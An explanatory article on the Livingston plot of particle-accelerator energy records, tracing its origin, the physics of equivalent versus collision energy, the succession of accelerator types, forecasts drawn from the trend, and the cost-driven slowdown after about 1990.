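# The Livingston plot: particle accelerator energy as a smooth trend across changing technologies

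## What does the Livingston plot show, and who first drew it?

The Livingston plot charts the energies that particle accelerators have reached since about 1930. An accelerator uses electric fields to drive charged particles, such as protons or electrons, to high speed. Physicists smash these particles into matter or into one another to learn what nuclei and their parts are made of. The horizontal axis shows the year each machine began work, and the vertical axis shows its energy in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt; MeV, GeV and TeV stand for a million, a billion and a trillion electronvolts. From about 1930 to about 1990 the record machines lie near a straight line, which is surprising because a different design took over each time an earlier one reached its limit.

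The line is straight only because the vertical scale is logarithmic, so each equal step up the axis multiplies the energy by ten instead of adding a fixed amount. On this scale, a quantity that grows by a constant percentage each year traces a straight line, and a higher percentage makes the line steeper. In *Needs versus means in high-energy physics* (1980), by Panofsky, then director of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, the axis runs from 100,000 eV to 1,000 TeV. That span of ten factors of ten is too wide for an ordinary scale to be useful.

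Most versions have a separate curve for each accelerator type, a group of machines that share one working principle. Each curve climbs steeply and then levels off. One example is the cyclotron, which uses a magnetic field to send particles past the same electrodes many times. Livingston recalled in *History of the Cyclotron* (1959) that the first small cyclotron brought hydrogen ions to 80,000 eV in January 1931, and that a larger one had reached 4.8 MeV by November 1932, sixty times as much in under two years. That pace could not last, because protons in an ordinary cyclotron can reach only 20 to 30 MeV, according to Hellborg's textbook chapter in *Accelerators*.

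The famous straight line on the Livingston plot is an envelope, a curve drawn through the highest-energy machines of each period, whatever their type. Symmetry's *Livingston plot*, an article in a particle-physics magazine, counts more than 17,000 accelerators at work around the world in industry, hospitals and research institutions, and almost all of them would fall below the line.

### Livingston and the origin of the chart

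M. Stanley Livingston (1905–1986) was a graduate student at Berkeley in the summer of 1930 when Ernest Lawrence suggested that he write his thesis on whether ions circling in a magnetic field could gain energy repeatedly from the same modest voltage. They could, and the device became the cyclotron. On 9 January 1932 Livingston's eleven-inch machine brought protons to 1.22 MeV, the first time anyone had accelerated particles past a million electronvolts, according to the memoir by his colleague Courant (1997), *Milton Stanley Livingston*. Twenty years later Livingston, Courant and Hartland Snyder published strong focusing, an arrangement of magnets that keeps a beam narrow, making much larger machines affordable. Nicholas Christofilos, an engineer in Greece, had worked it out earlier and written to Berkeley, but staff there filed his paper with the crank letters. Livingston also wrote the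 field's standard books, including *High-energy Accelerators* in 1954 and, with John Blewett, *Particle Accelerators* in 1962.

Writers disagree about which of these first included the chart. Symmetry traces it to the 1954 book. The blogger beamjockey (2009) reproduces it from the 1962 book in *A New Dot on the Livingston Curve*, and the radio astronomer Ekers (2010) cites the same book in *Big and Small*. Hellborg says only that Livingston first made such a plot in the 1960s.

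The Livingston plot existed by 1959, so it did not originate in the 1960s, and it may be older. On 1 May 1959 Livingston gave a lecture in memory of Lawrence, who had recently died. The version that *Physics Today* printed that October ends with a graph that Livingston says he had "recently" prepared. The graph has all the features of the Livingston plot: a logarithmic energy scale, a curve for each accelerator type with points at the dates of new records, and an envelope that he calls "almost linear". The word "recently" suggests that the plot did not first appear in *High-energy accelerators* (1954), though he may have been redrawing an earlier figure. That book was a 157-page survey with a chapter on each of the main post-war machines. It could well have included such a chart, but the list of chapters does not show whether it did.

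Ekers also says, without citing a source, that Enrico Fermi originally presented the example in 1954. Fermi did speak about high-energy accelerators on 29 January 1954, in his address as retiring president of the American Physical Society; the date comes from an editor's note to *Physics at Columbia University* (1955), the transcript of another Fermi talk. Fermi looked ahead to far larger machines, so he may well have noticed the exponential growth before Livingston wrote about it. But the evidence points to Livingston as the first to draw the chart with separate curves and a common envelope.

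The best-known number also comes from the 1959 text, where Livingston read from the envelope that energy had risen tenfold every six years, and more than 10,000-fold since the first practical accelerators. He offered no theory of why the line should be straight. The graph was a tribute, and he told readers tempted to extend it to 1970 that they were sensing the "exponentially rising spirit" of Lawrence's laboratory in its early days.

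### Beam energy, collision energy and equivalent energy

Livingston plotted beam energy, the energy of each particle in the beam. This was a fair way to compare his record machines because they were all fixed-target machines, in which the beam strikes matter at rest. It stopped being fair in the 1960s, when physicists began to build colliders, in which two beams meet head-on.

The reason is that momentum is conserved. When a fast proton hits a proton at rest, the debris must keep the pair's forward momentum, so most of the energy goes into carrying it forward and only the remainder can make new particles. In a head-on collision between equal beams, the two momenta cancel and all of the energy is available. Physicists call the available energy the collision energy, or centre-of-mass energy, because they measure it in the frame where the momenta add up to zero.

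The conversion takes one line of relativity. For any set of particles, the square of the total energy minus the square of the total momentum (times the speed of light) is the same for every observer, and in the centre-of-mass frame it is simply the collision energy squared. For a proton of energy E hitting a proton at rest, with m the rest energy of a proton (0.938 GeV), the sum comes to

(collision energy)² = 2mE + 2m²

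At high energies the last term hardly matters. Dropping it and solving for E gives the equivalent energy, which is the beam energy a fixed-target machine would need, hitting a proton at rest, to match a collider:

equivalent energy ≈ (collision energy)² / (2 × proton rest energy)

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, collides protons at 13.6 TeV. To match that, a fixed-target machine would need a beam of about 98,600 TeV, which is the square of 13.6 divided by twice the proton's rest energy (0.001877 TeV). Colliders took over because of this advantage. CERN's first proton collider, the ISR, had beams of about 30 GeV, no higher than those of the fixed-target synchrotrons of 1960. Colliding them head-on gave 60 GeV, which a fixed-target machine could match only with a beam of 1,900 GeV.

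| Collider | Beam energy | Collision energy | Equivalent energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR (CERN) | 0.03 TeV | 0.06 TeV | 1.9 TeV |
| Tevatron (Fermilab, near Chicago) | 0.9 TeV | 1.8 TeV | about 1,700 TeV |
| LHC (CERN) | 6.8 TeV | 13.6 TeV | about 98,600 TeV |

Equivalent energy lets old and new machines share one chart, since for a fixed-target machine it is just the beam energy. Panofsky (1973), in *High Energy Physics Horizons*, was already discussing the chart in these terms. But the choice of unit helps keep the line straight. By Courant's figures, the record beam energy rose from 1.22 MeV in January 1932 to a little over 1 GeV in May 1952, or tenfold every seven years. It then rose to 900 GeV by 1986, or tenfold only every eleven or twelve years. Growth in equivalent energy did not slow. It went from 1 GeV in 1952 to the Tevatron's 1,700 TeV in the late 1980s, or tenfold every six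 years or slightly less. Equivalent energy is a fair measure, because a collider produces the same collisions as a fixed-target machine of that energy would. Still, anyone who cites the straight line should know that, for colliders, equivalent energy rises with the square of the beam energy.

### Comparing the published growth rates

Equivalent energy rises with the square of collision energy, so a tenfold rise in collision energy is a hundredfold rise in equivalent energy. On a logarithmic chart, the line for the same colliders is therefore twice as steep in equivalent energy as in collision energy. Published exponential growth rates for the same colliders can differ by a factor of two, depending on which energy is used.

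Published growth rates can look different because they use different measures of energy. In their 1997 review *High Energy Colliders*, Palmer and Gallardo plot equivalent energy and find growth of about 33-fold per decade. In *Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale*, King fits only the colliders, in units proportional to collision energy, and finds a tenfold rise every 13 years. King's rate looks half as fast, but the two agree almost exactly when converted to the same measure.

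| Source | Quantity | Published rate | Years per tenfold rise | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livingston, 1959 | beam energy | 10 times in 6 years | 6 | 47% |
| Panofsky, 1980 | equivalent energy | 10 times in 7 years | 7 | 39% |
| Palmer and Gallardo, 1997 | equivalent energy | 33 times in 10 years | 6.6 | 42% |
| King, 2000 | proportional to collision energy | 10 times in 13 years | 13 | 19% |
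| King, converted | equivalent energy | – | 6.5 | 43% |

The gap between six years and seven matters because it compounds to a factor of about 27 over sixty years.

The looseness comes partly from the method. Palmer and Gallardo start from 100,000 eV in 1930 and end at 10¹⁵ eV with the Tevatron in 1988. Those endpoints alone imply a tenfold rise every 5.8 years, which is faster than the line Palmer and Gallardo draw. King warns that the details of Livingston plots vary between publications.

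Specialists have confused the units too. Panofsky wrote in 1980 that "collision energies" had grown tenfold about every seven years, but his chart plots storage rings, the machines that collide circulating beams, at their equivalent energy. Symmetry printed a correction because it had adapted its chart from a 2001 report on accelerator research and kept the scale, but left out the sentence explaining that collider energies were equivalent energies. On that scale the LHC is at nearly 100,000 TeV, which would confuse readers who know it as a 14 TeV machine. beamjockey linked to the magazine's article and described the modern chart as showing centre-of-mass energy.

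The slope doubles only well above the proton's rest energy of about 1 GeV. When a slow proton hits another at rest, half of its kinetic energy is available, so for the machines of the 1930s a chart of available energy would climb as steeply as Livingston's. No single factor therefore converts the whole sixty-year line from one measure of energy to the other.

### Constituent energy and the case for the logarithm

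Even collision energy overstates the energy available in a proton collider. A proton's energy is shared among its quarks and the gluons that bind them. A proton collision usually involves one constituent from each side, and the two carry only a fraction of the total energy. King divides the collision energy by six to get the constituent energy, and cautions that other estimates differ by a factor of two or more in either direction. Palmer and Gallardo divide by seven, within a range of three to ten. By King's rule, the LHC's collision energy of 13.6 TeV gives a constituent energy of about 2.3 TeV. Electrons have no known parts, so an electron–positron collider can use its full collision energy. King's chart therefore has two parallel lines, and proton colliders reach a given constituent energy about eight years before electron colliders. Dividing by a constant lowers a line on a logarithmic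 chart but does not change its slope.

King also gives a physical reason for plotting energy on a logarithmic scale. Accelerators exist largely to find new particles, and heavier particles take more energy to make. If the pattern of particle masses depends on their ratios rather than their differences, then going from 1 to 10 GeV opens as much new territory as going from 10 to 100. King's evidence is that the masses of the known elementary particles are spread fairly evenly along a logarithmic scale. On this view, the logarithm of energy measures a collider's discovery reach, so sixty years of exponential growth in energy produced a linear advance in physics, which King admits accelerator builders might find depressing.

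The argument is reasonable but rests on only about a dozen known particle masses, and nothing guarantees that the next particle will follow the same spacing. King was also making a case for building larger colliders. Panofsky offers some independent support from the theory of the strong force, which binds quarks together. The theory's predictions change only logarithmically with the critical quantities, so a small increase in energy barely tests it.

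A collider's power also depends on its luminosity, the number that, multiplied by a reaction's cross section (a measure of how likely the reaction is), gives the rate of events. Cross sections for the basic processes fall as the inverse square of the energy, so luminosity has to grow as the square of the energy to keep the event rate constant. Palmer and Gallardo estimate that ten times the luminosity is worth about twice the energy, and they combine the two into a rough "physics energy" for each proton machine. From the Tevatron to the LHC as designed, collision energy rises about eightfold, physics energy about ninefold, and equivalent energy, the quantity on the usual Livingston plot, about sixtyfold.

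## How did energy keep rising when each type of accelerator reached a limit?

Each type of accelerator stopped improving for a particular reason, and physicists kept energy rising by finding a design that avoided the problem. Each new design usually kept much of the old one. The LHC, for example, is a synchrotron, a type that dates from the 1940s. The table gives one or two leading machines of each type.

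| Type | Machine | Year | Beam energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrostatic | Cockcroft and Walton's, Cambridge | 1932 | 0.4 MeV |
| Cyclotron | Livingston's eleven-inch, Berkeley | 1932 | 1.22 MeV |
| Synchrocyclotron | 184-inch, Berkeley | 1946 | 190 MeV |
| Weak-focusing synchrotron | Cosmotron, Brookhaven | 1952 | 1 GeV, later 3 GeV |
| Strong-focusing synchrotron | Proton Synchrotron, CERN | 1959 | 28 GeV |
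| Proton collider | ISR, CERN | 1971 | 31 GeV |
| Collider with superconducting magnets | Tevatron, Fermilab | 1986 | 900 GeV |
| | LHC, CERN | 2010 | 3.5 TeV, later 6.8 TeV |

### From high voltage to the cyclotron

The simplest accelerator sends a charged particle across one large, steady voltage. A proton that crosses a million volts gains 1 MeV, so more energy requires more voltage. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton used rectifiers and capacitors to turn an alternating voltage into a larger steady one, and in 1932 they used it to accelerate protons that split lithium nuclei. Robert Van de Graaff's generator reached higher voltages by carrying charge to a metal terminal on a moving belt.

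Electrical breakdown limits all these machines. At a high enough voltage, a spark discharges the terminal. Holzer (2017), in *Introduction to Particle Accelerators and their Limitations*, puts the maximum at about a million volts per metre without a special insulating gas. With such a gas, modern Van de Graaff machines reach 15 to 20 million volts, according to *Particle accelerators* (2014). A tandem machine uses that voltage twice. Negative ions accelerate towards a positive terminal, lose electrons in a thin foil inside it, and leave as positive ions that the same terminal repels. This doubles the energy for a proton, but sparks still limit the voltage.

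Accelerators got past this limit by giving each particle many small pushes instead of one large one. Gustaf Ising proposed the idea in 1924, and Rolf Widerøe made it work in 1928. *Collider Experiment*, a set of 2001 lectures by Spiropulu, describes how Widerøe applied 25,000 volts across each of two successive gaps and produced potassium ions of 50 keV, twice the energy one gap could give. The voltage alternated, and metal tubes shielded the ions whenever it would have slowed them down. The final energy now depended on the number of gaps. But a faster particle travels further in each half-cycle, so each tube has to be longer than the last, and a high-energy machine of this kind has to be very long.

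The cyclotron saves the length, because its magnetic field brings the particles back to the same gap twice per turn. It works because a faster particle also follows a larger circle, and the two effects cancel:

time per turn = 2π × mass / (charge × magnetic field)

The formula does not include speed, so a voltage alternating at one fixed frequency stays synchronized with the particle as it spirals outward.

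Relativity breaks this timing because a particle's inertia grows with its energy, so each turn takes slightly longer than the one before. At 25 MeV, near the cyclotron's energy limit, a proton needs about 2.7% more time per turn than a slow proton. The delay accumulates until the proton reaches the gap when the voltage slows it down. Cyclotron builders ran into this limit in the late 1930s, according to Spiropulu.

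The synchrocyclotron lowers the frequency of the voltage as the particles take longer to complete each turn. The frequency can match only one bunch of particles at a time, and the particles in a bunch never have exactly the same energy, so physicists had to know whether the bunch would stay together. Vladimir Veksler in Moscow and Edwin McMillan in the United States independently showed in the mid-1940s that it would. A proton with slightly too much energy takes longer to go round and arrives late, when the voltage has begun to fall, so it gets a smaller push, while one with too little energy arrives early and gets a larger push. This principle, called phase stability, allowed synchrocyclotrons to accelerate protons to about 1 GeV, although the beam was weaker and came in pulses.

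### Rings of magnets

The synchrocyclotron's limit was the size of its magnet. Particles spiral outwards from the centre, so a single magnet has to cover the whole disc. How large a disc follows from balancing two forces. The magnetic force on a particle is its charge times its speed times the field, and holding the particle on a circle takes a force equal to its momentum times its speed divided by the radius. The speeds cancel, which leaves momentum equal to charge times field times radius. In the units that accelerator physicists use, this becomes

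momentum in GeV/c ≈ 0.3 × field in tesla × radius in metres

At high energies, a proton's momentum in GeV/c nearly equals its energy in GeV. A 1 GeV proton has a momentum of 1.7 GeV/c, so in a field of 2 tesla it needs a radius of 2.8 metres. A 10 GeV proton in the same field needs 18 metres. A solid magnet of that radius would contain more than 250 times as much iron as a 1 GeV magnet with the same proportions.

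A synchrotron raises the magnetic field in step with the particles' momentum, so the radius of their path stays constant and the machine needs magnets only along a narrow ring instead of across a full disc. Brookhaven's Cosmotron worked this way, and in 1957 a synchrotron at Dubna, near Moscow, reached 10 GeV.

These early synchrotrons were expensive because their beams were wide. They kept particles in the ring with weak focusing, in which the magnetic field falls off slightly towards the outside and steers stray particles back. The particles still strayed far from the centre of the beam pipe, so the pipe had to be wide and the magnets around it bulky. Spiropulu reports that in the early 1950s physicists expected such machines to reach no more than about 10 GeV.

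Strong focusing removed that limit with pairs of magnetic lenses. One lens squeezes the beam horizontally and spreads it vertically, and the next does the reverse. Together they squeeze the beam in both directions, because the force on a particle grows with its distance from the centre, and particles are further out when they pass through a squeezing lens. A narrow beam needs only a narrow pipe and small magnets, so a laboratory could afford a much larger ring. By 2001 Spiropulu thought that machines of 10 to 100 TeV were technically possible and that cost was the only obstacle.

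Electrons needed different machines because they approach the speed of light at such low energies that a cyclotron is useless for them. Physicists first turned to the betatron, in which a changing magnetic field both steers and accelerates the beam. Donald Kerst built one in 1941. Synchrotrons soon replaced it in research, but electron synchrotrons are limited because electrons on a curved path radiate energy, and the loss per turn grows as the fourth power of the beam energy. At LEP, the 27-kilometre electron–positron ring at CERN, doubling the beam energy from 50 to 100 GeV raised the loss per turn from 200 MeV to 3.2 GeV. A proton is 1,836 times heavier than an electron and loses about ten trillion times less energy at the same beam energy and radius, so the highest beam energies have come from protons.

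### Colliders and superconducting magnets

With strong focusing, a laboratory could always reach a higher beam energy by building a larger ring. But in a fixed-target machine, collision energy grows only as the square root of beam energy, so a ring a hundred times larger gives collisions ten times as energetic. In a collider, collision energy grows in direct proportion to beam energy. At the Tevatron, which could run both ways, protons of about 1,000 GeV produced 41 GeV of collision energy in a fixed target and 2,000 GeV against an opposing beam, according to Spiropulu.

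Colliders came late because beams are far less dense than solid matter, so most particles in two crossing beams miss each other. Spiropulu puts the luminosity of a fixed-target experiment as high as 10³⁷ per square centimetre per second, and that of a good collider at about 10³², a hundred thousand times lower. Physicists made up part of the difference with storage rings, which keep two beams circulating for hours so they cross repeatedly. For collisions between protons and antiprotons, they also needed stochastic cooling, a way of gathering scattered antiprotons into a dense beam.

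A ring's maximum energy depends on its radius and magnetic field, and superconducting magnets raised the field. An ordinary electromagnet relies on an iron core, which adds little once the field passes about 2 tesla. Superconducting wire carries very large currents without resistance, so it can produce higher fields without iron. Fermilab installed the superconducting Tevatron in the tunnel of its older ring. With the same radius and about twice the field, the Tevatron reached roughly twice the energy.

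The LHC's magnets reach 8.33 tesla. At that field, the formula gives a radius of 2.8 kilometres for the design energy of 7,000 GeV. The tunnel's radius is 4.3 kilometres because parts of the ring have no bending magnets. Barletta, Bai and colleagues (2014), in *Accelerator Capabilities*, call superconducting magnets the most critical technology for proton colliders and say that the LHC's magnets are the result of thirty years of development. A stronger field makes the tunnel cheaper, but the cost of the magnets rises roughly in proportion to the field, and the bending magnets already account for about half the cost of a collider.

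### Fermi's planet-sized accelerator

Enrico Fermi's address of January 1954 shows how the future looked before colliders and superconducting magnets. Battaglia (2007), in *The International Linear Collider*, recounts that Fermi imagined a proton accelerator as large as the Earth with magnets of 2 tesla. Scientific American's *Next-Gen Particle Accelerators to Surpass Large Hadron Collider* gives the radius as 8,000 kilometres, which would put the ring some 1,600 kilometres above the ground. The ring formula gives the momentum of each proton:

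0.3 × 2 × 8,000,000 = 4,800,000 GeV/c

That is an energy of about 5,000 TeV. In Fermi's machine these protons would strike protons at rest, so the collision energy is much lower:

√(2 × 0.938 × 4,800,000) ≈ 3,000 GeV, or 3 TeV

Fermi estimated the cost at $170 billion. The LHC, which has a ring about 4 kilometres in radius, passed 3 TeV in 2010 and cost about $10 billion.

Fermi had assumed that accelerators would keep using stationary targets and 2-tesla magnets. Scientific American attributes most of the difference to colliding beams, and the formula supports this. Two colliding beams of 1.5 TeV also produce a 3 TeV collision, but with Fermi's 2-tesla magnets they need a bending radius of only 2.5 kilometres, about 3,200 times smaller than with a stationary target. Using the LHC's magnets instead reduces the radius by another factor of four, to 600 metres.

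Fermi's machine was never practical, but his date was surprisingly good. According to Battaglia, he used Livingston's curve to predict that physicists could build it by 1994. Energy would have had to rise from 1 GeV in 1952 to 5,000 TeV in 1994, or tenfold every 6.3 years, which is close to the rate Livingston published in 1959. The leading machine in 1994, the Tevatron, had an equivalent energy of about 1,700 TeV, a third of Fermi's forecast. At the predicted rate, that is a lag of about three years on a trend that had held for forty years while the technology changed completely.

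Battaglia's account would also mean that Livingston had some version of his curve by January 1954. But Battaglia was writing half a century later, in a review of plans for a new collider, so his account is weak evidence about the chart's origin.

### Why was the envelope so smooth?

Panofsky gave the fullest explanation in 1973, in a conference talk and a magazine article. If the cost of a given type of accelerator rises only in proportion to its energy, and record energy grows tenfold every six years, then keeping pace with that type means spending ten times as much every six years. No government would do so for long, and Panofsky concluded that each technology becomes uncompetitive within a relatively short time. Laboratories then have a strong reason to switch to any design that costs less per GeV.

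Panofsky's figures fit this account. He wrote that energy had grown more than 100,000-fold over forty years, while the cost of a new installation had changed by only a factor of 10 to 100. Cost per unit of energy must therefore have fallen by a factor of at least 1,000 to 10,000. On the chart's logarithmic scale, larger budgets explain between a fifth and two fifths of the growth, and cheaper technology the rest.

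Panofsky gave these figures as round numbers, without listing each machine's cost, and as director of a large accelerator laboratory he had an interest in showing that the field gave good value. Even so, the Cosmotron did not cost anywhere near thousands of times as much per unit of energy as the first cyclotrons, and nobody could have paid for the accelerators of the 1970s at 1930s prices.

Budget growth also depended on changes in who paid. Ekers describes a progression from individual researchers to institutes, then to national and finally international facilities, with each step raising the limit on resources. By 1973, twelve countries funded CERN. This part of the explanation is well supported, but funding alone could not have kept energy rising.

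Falling costs explain why energy kept rising, but not why it rose without large jumps. Part of the reason is that if a new type of accelerator starts below the record and overtakes it later, the curve of record energy bends at the crossing point but does not jump. The curve jumps only when the first machine of a new type starts far above all earlier machines.

Few new types of accelerator began far above the existing energy record. The Cosmotron's first 1 GeV was about twice what the best synchrocyclotrons had reached, and CERN's Proton Synchrotron had less than three times the energy of the machine at Dubna. On Livingston's line, energy triples in about three years. The clearest exception was the ISR. Its 31 GeV beams were barely more energetic than the Proton Synchrotron's, but its equivalent energy of about 2,000 GeV was some seventy times the Proton Synchrotron's energy. The evidence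 that new types began near the record is therefore good for beam energy but much weaker for equivalent energy.

Long construction times probably helped too. Panofsky put the average time from proposal to completion at around ten years, longer than the six years in which energy rose tenfold. Laboratories therefore had to plan the next machine while still getting used to the last one, and he warned that any region that stopped advancing would be left with much less effective technology. Planning this early makes a long gap between records less likely, though it cannot guarantee that an invention will be ready when the old type reaches its limit.

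The chart also makes the succession look more orderly than it was, because it shows only the ideas that worked. In 1973 Panofsky named three technologies that might continue the trend: storage rings, superconducting components and "collective effect" accelerators. In one version of a collective-effect accelerator, a ring-shaped cloud of electrons would trap protons and carry them along. Storage rings and superconducting magnets later made the Tevatron and the LHC possible. Collective-effect accelerators never set a record, so they don't appear on the chart. In 1973 the chart showed that earlier limits had been overcome, but not which of the candidates would overcome the next one.

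None of this explains why the inventions arrived often enough to keep the line nearly straight for sixty years. Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, offers a partial answer for technology in general. He argues that a technology improves rapidly after each breakthrough until it reaches the next barrier, and that breakthroughs are not random because many engineers can see the barrier and work on it at once. As evidence, he cites inventions that several people made independently. Phase stability and strong focusing are two good examples from accelerators; Christofilos had worked out strong focusing before Livingston's group did. But the straight line depends on when breakthroughs happen, which Ayres says is very hard to predict.

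### Extrapolating the envelope

Technological forecasters turned this kind of pattern into a method. Hetman's *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a survey published by a NATO advisory group in 1977, describes plotting the S-shaped growth curve of each successive technology, drawing the envelope that touches them all, and extending the envelope. A forecaster who extended only the current technology's curve would predict that progress will stop when that technology reaches its limit. Fermi's extrapolation of 1954 engineering led to a ring larger than the Earth, while his extrapolation of the trend was off by about three years.

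Ayres was one of the method's defenders. In *Turning Point* (2006), he cites his earlier defence of it when he sets out the case that economic growth will continue because an economy has so much inertia that past trends are more likely to continue than to break. Ekers connects the accelerator chart with Derek de Solla Price, the historian of science who wrote *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). Price held that when exponential growth meets a ceiling, a field can become chaotic, die out, or start growing again by reorganising or changing its technology. Ekers considers accelerators a famous example of growth that continued because new technology kept arriving.

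The method assumes that a successor will always appear, and Hetman had doubts about it. He noted that writers had been repeating the same examples for a decade. His own example was a chart of transport speed from 1750 to 2000, which climbs from trains and aircraft to chemical rockets, then nuclear rockets and interstellar spacecraft, although no nuclear rocket had flown by 2000. Hetman expected that an envelope would eventually level off into an S-shaped curve, like the curves of the individual technologies beneath it.

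## Why did the growth in energy slow after about 1990?

Record energy kept rising after 1990, but much more slowly. The next machines cost more than governments were willing to pay, and no cheaper type of accelerator replaced the superconducting collider. Some physicists who made forecasts from the chart had expected this.

### Forecasts made from the chart

In 1973 Panofsky asked whether the technology of high-energy physics was running out, and his answer for the foreseeable future was a definite "no". He was right for at least the next fourteen years. Between the ISR in 1971 and the Tevatron in 1987, record equivalent energy rose from 2 TeV to 1,700 TeV, an average of tenfold every five and a half years. But his forecast had no end date, and it depended on the work being "well planned, supported and executed". Support was already a worry, since American high-energy physics had lost more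 than 20% of its staff between 1970 and 1972.

In 1980 Panofsky wrote that exponential growth would last at least another decade if laboratories built the machines they were planning. They built enough of them to keep the growth going. Brookhaven never finished its 800 GeV collider, ISABELLE, but CERN was soon colliding protons with antiprotons at 540 GeV, and Fermilab followed at 1.8 TeV. Panofsky also warned that going much beyond several TeV with protons, or about 150 GeV per beam with electrons, would take ideas that nobody had yet put into practice. He has been right so far about electrons, since LEP stopped at 105 GeV per beam and no electron ring has gone higher. He was too pessimistic about protons, because the LHC passed several TeV with an improved version of the superconducting ring.

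Three years later Panofsky was gloomier. *From Accelerators to Storage Rings to ?* (Panofsky, 1983) sorted the existing designs by how their cost grew with collision energy. Cost rose as the square of the energy for fixed-target machines and electron rings, and in direct proportion to it for proton colliders and linear colliders. No design offered the falling cost per unit of energy that had kept the line going. He expected the world to afford only a few more superconducting proton colliders, one of them in LEP's tunnel. After that, either a new technology would take over or the drive to higher energy would end. This was the best of the forecasts, and he based it on costs rather than on extending the line. The LHC is in LEP's tunnel, it is the only collider to have passed the Tevatron's energy, and no new technology has taken over.

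In 1997, Palmer and Gallardo revisited the Livingston trend and expected the LHC by 2005, with an equivalent energy of 10¹⁷ eV (100,000 TeV) that would "almost exactly continue this trend". CERN dates the LHC's first proton collisions to 2009. The collision energy reached 7 TeV in 2010, 13 TeV in 2015 and 13.6 TeV in 2022. The LHC therefore came within 10% of the forecast equivalent energy in 2015, ten years later than expected.

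### Measuring the slowdown

From the Tevatron at 1.8 TeV in 1987 to the LHC at 13.6 TeV in 2022, collision energy rose 7.6-fold and equivalent energy 57-fold. At the rate of tenfold every seven years that Panofsky published in 1980, this should have taken

7 × log₁₀(57) ≈ 12 years

It took 35. The table shows how the result changes with the machines and dates compared.

| From | To | Years | Gain in equivalent energy | Years per tenfold rise |
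|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tevatron, 1987 | LHC at 7 TeV, 2010 | 23 | 15 times | 19 |
| Tevatron, 1987 | LHC at 13 TeV, 2015 | 28 | 52 times | 16 |
| Tevatron, 1987 | LHC at 13.6 TeV, 2022 | 35 | 57 times | 20 |
| ISR, 1971 | LHC at 13.6 TeV, 2022 | 51 | 48,000 times | 11 |
| Cosmotron, 1952 | LHC at 13.6 TeV, 2022 | 70 | 100 million times | 9 |

Sources differ on when the Tevatron began. Shiltsev (2012), in *High Energy Particle Colliders*, counts a 26-year run ending in September 2011, which implies a start in 1985, while Palmer and Gallardo use 1988. Using either date changes the 20-year figure by little more than a year.

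The choice of starting machine matters much more. The Tevatron was well ahead of the long-run trend, so measuring from it exaggerates the slowdown. A line that starts at the Cosmotron's 1 GeV in 1952 and rises tenfold every seven years reaches 100 TeV by 1987, and the Tevatron had 17 times that. The LHC's 13.6 TeV came 14 years late on this line, but 23 years late on one drawn from the Tevatron. The Tevatron's lead also explains why Palmer and Gallardo could describe the LHC as on trend. At their growth rate, energy should have risen nearly 400-fold in the 17 years after the Tevatron, but the LHC's design offered only a 60-fold gain.

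Starting in 1952 has the opposite fault of understating the slowdown. The average from that date, a tenfold rise every nine years, combines 35 fast years with 35 slow ones.

### The price of a record machine

Tigner (2001), in *Does Accelerator-Based Particle Physics Have a Future?*, denied that accelerators were near a technical limit and attributed the slowdown mostly to cost. Over forty years, the cost of a proton machine per GeV of collision energy had fallen tenfold, but the highest energy had risen almost 2,000-fold, so the price of a new facility had risen about 200-fold. He argued that Congress might not have cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider if it had cost about $1 billion, and that CERN might already have finished the LHC if it had cost the same.

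These figures are not adjusted for inflation, which raised prices tenfold over the period. In real terms, the cost per GeV fell a hundredfold and a facility became about twenty times as expensive. The 2,000-fold rise in energy seems to include the LHC, which was still years from completion. The largest synchrotrons of 1960 gave collision energies of 7 or 8 GeV, and 2,000 times that is about the LHC's design energy of 14 TeV.

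Prices rose twentyfold while energy rose 2,000-fold, or four-million-fold in equivalent energy. On a logarithmic scale, larger budgets explain about a fifth of the rise in equivalent energy, which is at the low end of the range implied by Panofsky's figures for the forty years before 1973. So physicists had not begun to rely more heavily on money. But the early machines were cheap enough for their prices to multiply without much political notice, whereas by the 1990s the price was in the billions.

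Tigner also explained why costs had not fallen faster. The price of superconducting wire had dropped by more than a factor of five since 1982, after inflation. But each new machine needed more luminosity, which required far more intense and tightly focused beams and more elaborate vacuum and control systems. The United States also spent only about 1% of its high-energy physics resources on advanced accelerator research in 1980, and a little over 3% by 2001. Tigner was arguing for more of this research, so he had a reason to present the problem as one that new ideas could solve.

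Shiltsev (2014), in *A Phenomenological Cost Model for High Energy Particle Accelerators*, made the argument about cost more exact. He took 17 large machines that laboratories had built or carefully costed, and fitted a formula to their total costs. For colliders with superconducting magnets, in billions of 2014 dollars, it is

cost ≈ 2√(tunnel length / 10 km) + 2√(collision energy / 1 TeV) + 2√(electric power / 100 MW)

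Because of the square roots, ten times the energy costs only about three times as much in magnets, but keeping to the seven-year line would still require tripling that spending every 14 years. Shiltsev put the world's budget for particle physics at about $3 billion a year. If a third of it went to one collider for ten years, that collider could cost at most about $10 billion. His formula gives $14 billion for an LHC built from nothing, about $20 billion for the Superconducting Super Collider and $30 billion for a 100 TeV proton collider. CERN could afford the LHC partly because it already had the tunnel and the smaller accelerators that feed the ring.

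The formula is accurate only to about 30%. Only cost estimates exist for several of the 17 machines, and European estimates leave out so much that Shiltsev had to multiply them by 2 to 2.5 to match American ones. *High-Energy Particle Colliders* (Shiltsev, 2014) also gives a version with a coefficient of 3 instead of 2 for superconducting magnets, which raises the Super Collider's estimated cost to $27 billion. With either coefficient, the estimate is at least twice what he considered affordable.

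### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) was an American project to collide protons at 40 TeV in an 87-kilometre ring in Texas. Congress cancelled it in 1993. In *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, Canelli (2026) recalls that many physicists at Fermilab were still quietly sad about the cancellation when she arrived as a doctoral student a few years later.

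The SSC would have put energy ahead of the old trend. Its equivalent energy would have been about 850,000 TeV. If it had opened around 1999, the seven-year line from the Tevatron would have been at only about 90,000 TeV. The line does not reach the SSC's energy until 2006, so the project could have run seven years late without falling behind. Palmer and Gallardo, using their own line, judged that an SSC built on schedule would have come "a decade too early".

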